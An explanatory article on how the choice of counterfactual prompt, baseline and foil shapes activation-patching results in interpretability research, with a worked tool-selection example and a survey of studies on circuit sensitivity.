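# Counterfactual baselines for activation patching when a model picks among many options

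## How activation patching works and what the second prompt decides

Activation patching is a mechanistic interpretability method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Much of the work so far uses language models and short prompts with two plausible answers, where a suitable second input is easy to find. When an AI agent picks one tool out of dozens, there are many possible second inputs, and they can lead to different explanations of the same choice.

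### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes as "a shared communication channel". The stream starts as the vector that represents the token itself. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back.

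The components are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between token positions, for instance from the name of a building to the last word of the sentence. An MLP transforms the information at a single position. Because every component adds to the same stream, an early head can influence anything in the layers above it, so it is rarely possible to tell by inspection which components mattered for one output. A circuit is a subset of components said to carry out a task, and patching is researchers' main tool for finding one.

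### Two prompts and a patched run

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". "The Colosseum is in" is the clean prompt, whose output the researcher wants to explain. The researcher also picks a counterfactual prompt, which is similar but leads to a different output, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris". These prompts form a minimal pair because they differ in one controlled respect.

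The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence twice, once unchanged for comparison and once with one state, say the output of one MLP at one position, replaced by the saved Louvre state. All later layers compute from the altered state. If the patched run gives "Paris" a higher logit and "Rome" a lower one than the unchanged run does, the replaced state carried something that distinguishes the two sentences. *PatchLens* (2026), which tries to explain such techniques to non-experts, sums this up as two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. A full experiment repeats the patched run for many layers and positions.

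The second prompt determines what such a sweep can find. The states in the Colosseum run encode several facts: the sentence is in English, its subject is the Colosseum, and it states a location. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, so it locates where the model represents the language. Patching from the Louvre sentence locates the parts that handle the landmark and recall its city. Heimersheim and Nanda add a third pair, in which both prompts name the Colosseum but one calls for its city and the other for its country. Patching between these two locates the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves. The three results can all be correct because each pair of prompts tests for something different.

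Activation patching can't detect what a model does in the same way on both prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any component that only encodes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent". In their example, a model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the counterfactual swaps in a random name, the experiment studies how the model picks the right name over a random one, not how it produces a name at all. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for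 Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise found that automated searches for circuits were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

### The two directions

The Colosseum experiment copied a counterfactual state into the clean run, which practitioners call noising. If the model then stops giving the clean answer, the state that was replaced was necessary for that answer. Denoising copies a clean state into the counterfactual run and tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the clean answer.

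Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then maps the combination to "Prize". With random words as the counterfactual prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, because the model needs each of them to produce the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone does nothing while "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output also restores the head's contribution to it. A successful denoising patch in a late layer therefore doesn't show which earlier components contributed to the answer.

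The advantage shifts to denoising when components are redundant. If either of two components can produce the answer, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising finds both. Real models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails, but the takeover is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss, so a careful sweep can still detect the remaining effect.

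Sweeps in either direction usually change one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that such measurements generally cannot show whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head also changed. They tested this for one well-studied connection between two heads in GPT-2 small by intervening on both heads together. In the median run, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, which is reassuring for this connection but offers little guidance about others.

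### Baselines other than a second prompt

A baseline is whatever the researcher compares the clean run with. A counterfactual prompt is one kind of baseline, and several other kinds don't require a hand-built pair of prompts.

| Baseline | What replaces the clean state |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | The state from a run on a chosen second prompt |
| Resampling | The state from a run on a random prompt from the same dataset |
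| Noise | The state that results when the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors or to the state itself |
| Mean | The average state over a dataset |
| Zero | A vector of zeros |
| Learned constant | The one fixed value that least disturbs the model's outputs, found by optimisation |

A component's output may never come near zero in ordinary use, so replacing it with zero may disrupt later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needed, and only this effect measures how much the component matters. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state unlike any in its training.

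They proposed the learned constant to keep spoofing low, and compared it with the alternatives on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the learned constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. None of the four replacements carries information about the particular prompt, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. On this evidence, most of the damage measured by zeroing a typical component is an artefact of the zero. Among the methods that need no prompt pair, the learned constant also gave the component ranking closest to that from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero.

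Mueller and colleagues prefer real prompts for a related reason: each component then takes only values it would reach on some input. The combination of those values may still never occur, however. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small geometric proof. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates came from real states. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless when it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious when it activates a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. In the pernicious case, a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses.

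*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this happened in at most 0.8% of cases. In Qwen2.5-7B the share reached about 30% on one grammar task, but there an optimiser produced the intervention, and the experiment had barred it from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. Simply copying activations between real prompts looks fairly safe by this test, but the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only their combination is abnormal.

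### Scoring a patch

To say how far an output moved, most circuit studies use the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(chosen option) − logit(foil)

The foil is the rival option, "Paris" in the Colosseum example. Subtracting its logit cancels the contribution of any component that raises all city names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the model strongly favours the foil in the counterfactual run, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the foil's logit and look like it partly recovered the clean answer. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

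Researchers who propose a whole circuit also want to know how much of the behaviour it accounts for. They keep the circuit's components at their clean values, set all the others to the baseline, and compute the faithfulness ratio:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(full model) − m(baseline))

Here m is the logit difference. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the gap between the baseline and the full model, and 1 means that it recovers all of it. Suppose the full model scores 4 on the clean prompt, the counterfactual run scores −2 and the circuit scores 2.5. Faithfulness is then 4.5/6, or 0.75. If a mean baseline scored 1 and the circuit still scored 2.5, faithfulness would be 1.5/3, or 0.5. In practice the circuit's own score changes too, because the baseline supplies the activations outside the circuit. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret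 without knowing the baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports, from case studies of published circuits, that small, reasonable-looking changes in method often change the score significantly.

### A faster approximation

Activation patching needs a separate run for every state it tests. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and more than 200,000 individual neurons. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. Let a be a component's state in one run and a + δ its state in the other. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a), where M is the score, and the estimate is

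estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the state, and a single backward pass computes it for all components. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network downstream of the patched component. They derive a reliability score for identifying doubtful estimates and a correction that requires one more backward pass. Neither addresses the choice of prompts. Because δ is the difference between the two runs, the fast method still depends on what the second prompt varies or leaves fixed.

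### From two answers to a menu of tools

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a tool called get_weather. The developer describes it with a name, a plain-English description and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The "location" input is required and takes free text, while "unit" is optional and must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output containing the tool's name and input values. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, for tools a developer defines, the developer's application runs the call and returns the result to the model as further text.

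Agent prompts are long partly because they include tool definitions before the user's request. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions for a typical setup with five services, including GitHub and Slack, can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and Claude becomes less accurate at picking the right tool when more than 30 to 50 are available. Results from earlier tool calls add to the length. Patching every position in such a prompt is therefore a large job, though it is trivial for a short prompt like "The Colosseum is in".

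In the Colosseum case, the Louvre sentence supplied both the foil and the contrast, and the next token was the obvious place to measure. With a menu of tools, the analyst has to choose the foil, the contrast and the place to measure, which is a greater difficulty than the size of the prompt. The second prompt could ask for something that another tool provides, ask for something that needs no tool, or repeat the request with the chosen tool deleted from the menu. The first contrast concerns how the model tells tools apart, and the second concerns whether it calls one at all. The third shifts the position of every token after the deletion, and Li and Janson note that counterfactual prompts work well on text only when the two prompts match at nearly all positions.

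When a model picks one of forty tools, the other thirty-nine and a plain-text reply are all possible foils, and the analyst can score the choice against one or several of them. It is also unclear which output token to score. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) scores the first, which works when that token separates a call from a text reply. However, Claude often writes a sentence to the user before it makes a call. The tool's name comes later still, and Anthropic advises developers to begin names with the service, as in github_list_prs, so the names of tools from the same service can start with the same tokens.

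The same problem arises when a model fills in the arguments of a single tool call. The schema allows only two values for "unit", so the alternative is already determined, but "location" accepts any place name. One remedy is to list the alternatives in the prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) appends a list of permitted answers to sentences such as "Rome is the capital of", which makes the next token differ clearly between the two prompts. However, the model can then choose from the list instead of recalling the answer, and a patch may locate where it makes that choice. Listing alternatives is also awkward for open-ended plans, because two plans can describe the same first step in different words or share a long opening and differ only later. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a different plan before measuring the difference in logits.

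## A worked example: one weather request and four baselines

This example shows how the choice of counterfactual prompt and foil determines which component appears responsible for the model's choice. The numbers are invented and round enough to check by hand.

A model has three tools, which its prompt lists in the order forecast, email, air quality. It can also reply in plain text, so it has four options. The user writes "Get the forecast for Oslo" and the model calls the forecast tool. Each option begins with a different token, so the choice can be measured at a single token position. Each option's logit is the sum of contributions from four components.

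| Component | What it responds to | Forecast | Air quality | Email | Text reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user wants an action | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | The topic of the request | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Which weather tool fits | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Which tool comes first in the list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The forecast tool's logit is 3 higher than air quality's, 7 higher than email's and 10 higher than a text reply's. All four components contribute to it, but A raises every tool's logit equally, and B contributes equally to the two weather tools.

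### Four counterfactual prompts

The analyst runs the model on four counterfactual prompts and copies each component's state, one at a time, into the clean run. A component's credit is its share of the total fall in the logit difference:

credit = (clean difference − patched difference) / (clean difference − counterfactual difference)

With "Email Ana" as the counterfactual prompt, the user still wants an action, so A is unchanged. D is also unchanged because the list is the same. B now adds (0, 0, 6, 0), in the column order of the table, and C adds nothing. The email run has logits (4, 3, 9, 0), so the model picks email. With email as the foil, the logit difference is 10 − 3 = 7 in the clean run and 4 − 9 = −5 in the email run, a fall of 12. Patching B alone into the clean run lowers forecast to 6 and raises email to 9, so the difference falls by 10. Patching C alone lowers forecast to 8,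 so the difference falls by 2. B therefore gets 10/12 of the credit and C gets 2/12.

The same steps for all four prompts give these results:

| Counterfactual prompt | State that changes | Logits in that run | Foil | Logit difference, clean to counterfactual | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain how forecasts work" | A becomes (0, 0, 0, 8) | (7, 4, 0, 8) | Text reply | 10 to −1 | A 100% |
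| "Email Ana" | B becomes (0, 0, 6, 0), C becomes zero | (4, 3, 9, 0) | Email | 7 to −5 | B 83%, C 17% |
| "Get the air quality in Oslo" | C becomes (0, 2, 0, 0) | (8, 9, 3, 0) | Air quality | 3 to −1 | C 100% |
| The clean request with the tool list reversed | D becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) | (9, 8, 3, 0) | Air quality | 3 to 1 | D 100% |

Only five of the sixteen patches change any logit, because the other eleven replace a state with an identical one. An analyst who ran only the air quality prompt would report that C selects the forecast tool and would learn nothing about A, even though removing A would greatly weaken the model's tendency to call any tool. Another analyst who ran only the "Explain" prompt would credit A and miss C. Reversing the direction of the patches wouldn't reconcile the two reports, because noising and denoising give each component the same credit when the components' effects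 are additive.

With the reversed list, the model still picks the forecast tool, so the counterfactual run gives no new answer to use as a foil, and the analyst has to use the runner-up. D then gets full credit for a drop of 2 in the forecast tool's lead, even though the choice doesn't change. A percentage hides this because it divides by the gap between the two prompts, whatever its size. A score that recorded only whether the choice flipped would make the opposite mistake of giving D no credit, even though the order of the list would decide any request on which the forecast tool led by less than 2.

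### The same patches against a different foil

In the table above, each foil is the option that gains from the change of prompt. Choosing the foil this way is also common in circuit research. Mueller and colleagues use the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt as the foil. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do the same when they swap one landmark or name for another. When they corrupt a prompt with random noise instead, the noisy prompt has no correct answer, so they use the foil from the swapped prompt.

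The two choices don't have to match, though. Suppose the analyst keeps the "Email Ana" prompt but scores the forecast tool against air quality, perhaps because air quality was the runner-up in the clean run. Patching B lowers forecast from 10 to 6 and air quality from 7 to 3. The logit difference is 3 both before and after the patch, so B's measured effect is zero and the analyst attributes the whole effect to C. But the patched logits are (6, 3, 9, 0), so patching B has switched the model from calling the forecast tool to emailing Ana.

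The falls in logit difference for every pairing of prompt and foil are as follows.

| Counterfactual prompt | Against air quality | Against email | Against text reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain how forecasts work" | None | None | A 11 |
| "Email Ana" | C 2 | B 10, C 2 | B 4, C 2 |
| "Get the air quality in Oslo" | C 4 | C 2 | C 2 |
| Reversed list | D 2 | D 1 | D 1 |

A mismatched pair can be a valid choice. Scoring the "Email Ana" prompt against air quality shows which of the states that differ between an email request and a weather request favour one weather tool over the other, and C is the correct answer. But B's zero doesn't show that B plays no part in the choice of tool. With the "Explain" prompt and a mismatched foil, A's change lowers all three tools by 3, so the gap is zero and the credit formula is undefined.

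Philosophers of explanation study the same dependence on a foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that a cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another. In an example from David Lewis, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford didn't invite him. His wish to be near good friends doesn't, because he had friends at both places. Similarly, when the foil is air quality, component B adds 4 to both options, so it doesn't explain why the model picked one over the other.

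*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research from the social sciences, uses "foil" for the event that someone expected instead, and reserves "counterfactual" for the case in which the cause is absent. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) similarly distinguish contrastive explanations, which cover why a language model chose one token instead of a foil, from counterfactual explanations, which cover how to change the input to make the foil more likely. Activation patching requires choosing both a foil and a counterfactual input, so the two may not match.

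Yin and Neubig's own example is GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" does when the alternative is "walking". Without a foil, the word just before the gap usually gets the most credit, and that word mostly determines the grammar. They argue that a single score over tens of thousands of possible tokens mixes evidence about grammar with evidence about meaning.

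*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports measured effects for a model that decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Such models tend to answer "entailment" when every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from the model's internal representation and measured how much probability "entailment" lost relative to each foil separately. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect was 0.433 against "neutral" and 0.006 against "contradiction". An analyst who had used only "contradiction" as the foil would have dismissed one of the model's main shortcuts.

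### Averaging over several prompts

An analyst who can't settle on one counterfactual prompt may use several and average the results. Averaging the credits over the first three prompts gives A 33%, B 28% and C 39%, and D gets nothing because the list never changed. No individual comparison splits the credit this evenly. In two of them a single component gets all the credit, and in the third B gets five times as much as C. Someone who saw only the averages would naturally conclude that the model weighs three factors about equally.

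The ranking also depends on how the analyst averages the results. If the analyst adds up the raw falls in the logit difference before dividing, A gets 11 of 27, B gets 10 and C gets 6. C drops from first place to last because the air quality prompt has a small logit difference, and averaging percentages had given that prompt the same weight as the others. The ranking depends just as much on the mix of prompts. With ten variants of the email request and one air quality request, the average credit would be 76% for B and 24% for C.

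A mean baseline has the same problem. In an additive model, patching in the average of three states produces exactly the average of their three effects, as long as the foil stays the same. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves a similar result for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the input's features. For several common versions of the method, a feature's credit relative to a set of reference inputs is the average of its credits relative to each one.

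Merrick and Taly also show that such an average can badly mislead. Their model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. On average, the hour of the day accounted for only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for the temperature. But when they compared the prediction with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest effect in over 60% of the comparisons. Its effects were positive against some references and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled out in the average.

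Merrick and Taly recommend choosing references that fit the question. For example, to explain why an essay got a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, not with all the essays. When the question is still open, they group references with similar credits and average only within each group. In the weather example, this would keep the three prompts separate. A mean over prompts is most useful when the analyst has already checked that the prompts give similar results. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which works with a real tool menu, averages each component's effect over 10 pairs of tools. The more the pairs differ, the less informative such an average is about any one pair.

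### Scoring one option against many

The other way to avoid choosing a foil is to score the chosen option against several rivals at once. The table gives five scores and applies each to the same two patched runs from the "Email Ana" prompt. In the formulas, z is a logit, c is the chosen option, f is a foil and j is any option, while p and q are the probabilities in the clean and patched runs.

| Score | Formula | Clean value | Effect of B | Effect of C |
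|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foil (email) | z_c − z_f | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Best rival | z_c − max z_j, over j ≠ c | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean of the options | z_c − mean z_j, over all j | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds | z_c − log Σ exp(z_j), over j ≠ c | 2.98 | 5.98 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence | Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j), over all j | 0 | 2.99 | 0.17 |

The effect is a fall in the first four scores and a rise from zero in KL divergence. B's share of the two effects ranges from 70% with the mean to 95% with KL divergence, although the runs are identical. B has a larger effect than C on every score here, but each score leaves out some information.

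The **one-foil** score ignores every option except the two in the subtraction. If the analyst patches C from the air quality prompt and scores forecast against a text reply, the difference falls from 10 to 8, so forecast still appears to be the model's choice even though the model has switched to air quality.

The margin over the strongest rival is positive exactly when the model makes the original choice, so it is a good test of whether a patch changed the decision. But a patch can also change which option is the strongest rival, and the change in margin then mixes two comparisons. Patching A from the "Explain" prompt moves forecast by 11 relative to a text reply, yet the margin falls by only 4, because the strongest rival is air quality before the patch and the text reply after it.

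The runner-up may also be a poor foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on standard benchmarks, using a method that traces a logit difference back through the network without patching. As the foil, they chose the highest-ranked alternative token that put the model back on a correct course when inserted, and they required a logit difference above 1. Only 17.0% of 300 failures on an agent benchmark yielded a usable pair of tokens, compared with 40.7% of 91 failures on a mathematics benchmark. An analyst who insists on a clean foil may therefore explain only a small and unrepresentative share of a model's choices.

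**The mean of the options.** *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change over all four answers to a multiple-choice question. Like the logit difference, this cancels any boost shared by all the options, but it gives a very unlikely option as much weight as a close competitor. After the patch to B, the forecast tool's logit is still 1.5 above the mean, although it is 3 below email's.

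The **log-odds** of the chosen option are log(p_c / (1 − p_c)), which for these four options gives the formula in the table. The clean value of 2.98 is almost the same as the margin of 3 over air quality, because the nearest rival dominates the sum in that formula. If some component raised email's logit from 3 to 5, the one-foil score against email would fall by 2 and the log-odds by only 0.11. A long menu can have the reverse problem, where many weak rivals together outweigh the one strong rival. Twenty tools with a logit of 5 each count together for about as much as one tool with a logit of 8.

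Log-odds also avoid the uneven scale of plain probability. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that the small step from 99% to 99.9999% corresponds to an increase of 9.22 in the token's logit. Probability can also miss effects when it is close to zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a component that works against the right name could lower that average by at most 0.03. Their probability-based sweep missed one such head that the logit difference detected.

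**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far the whole distribution has moved from the clean one, so it needs no foil. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a patch helped or hurt the chosen option. It also doesn't show which rival gained. Because it weights every option by its clean probability, on its own it reveals little about a rise in an option that began near zero. In a real model, the sum usually runs over the whole vocabulary. This catches side effects that the other scores miss, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also picks up a lot of variation the analyst may not care about.

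KL divergence also makes it hard to divide credit between components, because their separate scores need not add up to their joint score. Patching B alone gives 2.99 and patching C alone gives 0.17, for a total of 3.16, but patching both gives 4.85. The components in this example don't interact, so the whole discrepancy comes from the score.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, since this adds almost no work compared with running the model. With many options, it makes sense to save every option's logit after each patch. The analyst can then change the foil without repeating the experiment, and can see when an unexpected option has the highest logit.

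### When components depend on each other

The credits in the example add up to 100% because the components act independently, unlike those of a real network. Suppose C takes the topic from B and favours the forecast tool only if the topic is weather. Patching B from the "Email Ana" prompt now also switches C off, and the logit difference falls by 12 instead of 10. Patching C alone still lowers it by 2. The credits are now 12/12 and 2/12, which total 117% because both include C's contribution. Holding C at its clean value while patching B returns B's effect to 10.

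*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect of patching a set of components includes interaction terms for its pairs and larger subsets, so individual scores may not predict the joint result. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak sum of the single-layer effects. They used probability as the score, which is not additive even when components are, so some of the excess may come from the score rather than from interactions between layers.

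## Names, facts and proteins: does another corrupted input find another circuit?

In the weather example, patching with each counterfactual prompt picked out a different component because the numbers were invented so that each component had a separate function. Components in real networks may not be so cleanly separated. Several studies have tested real models by keeping the task the same and changing only the corrupted input. Most use short tasks with known answers, and the most studied of these is completing a sentence with the right name.

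### Mary, John and the repeated name

The Mary-and-John task, in which a model completes "John gave an apple to" with "Mary", is known as indirect object identification. A model can solve it by identifying which name occurs twice and answering with the other. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small that does roughly this. Duplicate Token and Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads use that signal to make later heads, called Name Movers, attend less to "John". The Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to into the output, while two Negative Name Movers make the correct answer less likely.

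Zhang and Nanda searched for these heads using several corrupted versions of the sentence. One replaces the second "John" with "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", so the right answer becomes "John". Another keeps the second "John" but puts two random names in the opening clause, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave an apple to". This removes both "Mary" and the repetition. A third keeps the words but adds random noise to the input vector of the second "John".

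They patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run, and counted a head as found if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. With the logit difference as the score, they found these numbers of heads:

| Heads in the published circuit | "John" replaced by "Mary" | Random names in the opening clause | Noise on the second "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
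| Induction (2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S-Inhibition (4) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Name Mover (3) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative Name Mover (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All the heads in the table belong to the published circuit, so none of the searches was wrong. But someone who ran only the first search would conclude that the model mainly works out which name to suppress, and someone who ran only the second, that it mainly copies a name.

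The direction of the patch probably explains much of this split. An S-Inhibition head steers the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name. In the "Mary gave" sentence, restoring that signal is enough to turn their attention back to "Mary", which is still in the opening clause. The "Alice and Bob" sentence does not contain "Mary", so only a head whose own output carries the name can restore it. Noising would probably find the S-Inhibition heads even with random names, because it would remove their signal from a run in which "Mary" is present. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, and they recommend corrupting different tokens where the task allows it.

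The cut-off also exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A head just below two standard deviations counts as missing even if it has a real effect, and a few very strong heads can raise the threshold for the others. The cut-off less easily explains why the second search found none of the four S-Inhibition heads.

### Noise and facts

In the table, adding noise finds nearly the same heads as replacing the second "John" with "Mary", but the corrupted runs differ. On clean sentences, the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" averages 0.58. Replacement preserves this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, whereas noise leaves attention divided between "Mary" at 0.26 and the first "John" at 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads together, they recovered the full logit difference after replacement (1.04 on a scale where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. Under noise,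 two of their three scores also made one early head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the mechanism they were trying to measure.

The difference was larger for factual recall. Meng and colleagues used noise in 2022 to argue that language models recall facts mainly in early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about which city the Kinkakuji Temple is in. They restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing one subject with another gave no prominent peak there. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with subject replacement.

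At least two explanations fit this result, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The first is that noise can destroy more information. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Kinkakuji Temple replaces one landmark with another, so it can't reveal layers that only encode that the subject is a landmark. Noise can destroy that information too, and a higher peak may reflect that the patch restores more. The second explanation is that noise may put the network into states it never normally reaches.

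Noise also does not always exaggerate how concentrated a computation is. On addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. Another test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. With the logit difference as the score, noise and token replacement each identified five helpful heads in GPT-2 small, and three of these heads were the same. Noise also flagged three heads as harmful, while token replacement flagged none.

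### Rescoring a published circuit

The baseline also matters when researchers score a finished circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the published name circuit fixed and varied how they scored it. In the original test, Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They reported that the circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, with no baseline subtracted from either.

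Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from a single random sentence instead of an average. They were also lower when activations were replaced at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Replacing individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the scores. Some scores exceeded 100%, and others fell below zero, where the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. The combination that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

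The original score divides one average logit difference by another. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts instead gave substantially higher results, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause, and they rose with the number of sentences in the mean baseline.

These results show that the score is fragile, but not that a new search would find a different circuit, because the circuit stayed the same throughout. Miller and his co-authors made the case that the circuit can differ, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token. Zeroing it destroys this information, so a circuit found with zeros must include the connection. Patching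 it from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so a circuit found that way can leave it out. Three automated search methods had appeared to make mistakes on such models because the reference circuit assumed zeros, while the methods used patches from other inputs. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference matched the method.

The same reasoning applies to names. A zero baseline is suitable if researchers want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. If they take that behavior for granted, they can use a mean over similar sentences instead. The MIB benchmark avoids the issue by assigning each input a fixed counterfactual, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. This keeps scores comparable, but a method's ranking doesn't show how its circuits would change with another baseline.

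### Different circuits that do the same work

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared the circuits themselves in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varying one setting after another in a fast gradient-based search. Two of their searches on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct differ only in the baseline. On a year-completion task, a mean baseline gave a circuit of 28 connections and a paired counterfactual prompt gave one of 16. The reported overlap with the median circuit implies that all 16 are among the 28. The larger circuit failed to reproduce the model's answer on 19% of prompts and the smaller on 20%, so the 12 extra connections made almost no difference to this failure rate.

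On subject-verb agreement, the two baselines gave circuits that differed by one connection. On the name task, each baseline gave a circuit with seven connections. But all four circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so they reveal little about how the model does either task.

A second experiment on GPT-2 small varied the strength of the noise used to corrupt the input, from 0.01 to 5. The selected components shifted as the noise grew, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Méloux and his co-authors conclude that a circuit is always relative to the exact definition of the counterfactual, and they recommend varying the noise strength and reporting how the circuit changes.

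Some of this variation has nothing to do with the baseline. When Méloux and colleagues kept every setting fixed and redrew the prompts from the same dataset, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The 16-connection and 28-connection circuits share 57% by the same measure. The 56% is an average over several models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that circuits found with different baselines can be as similar as circuits found with the same baseline and redrawn prompts.

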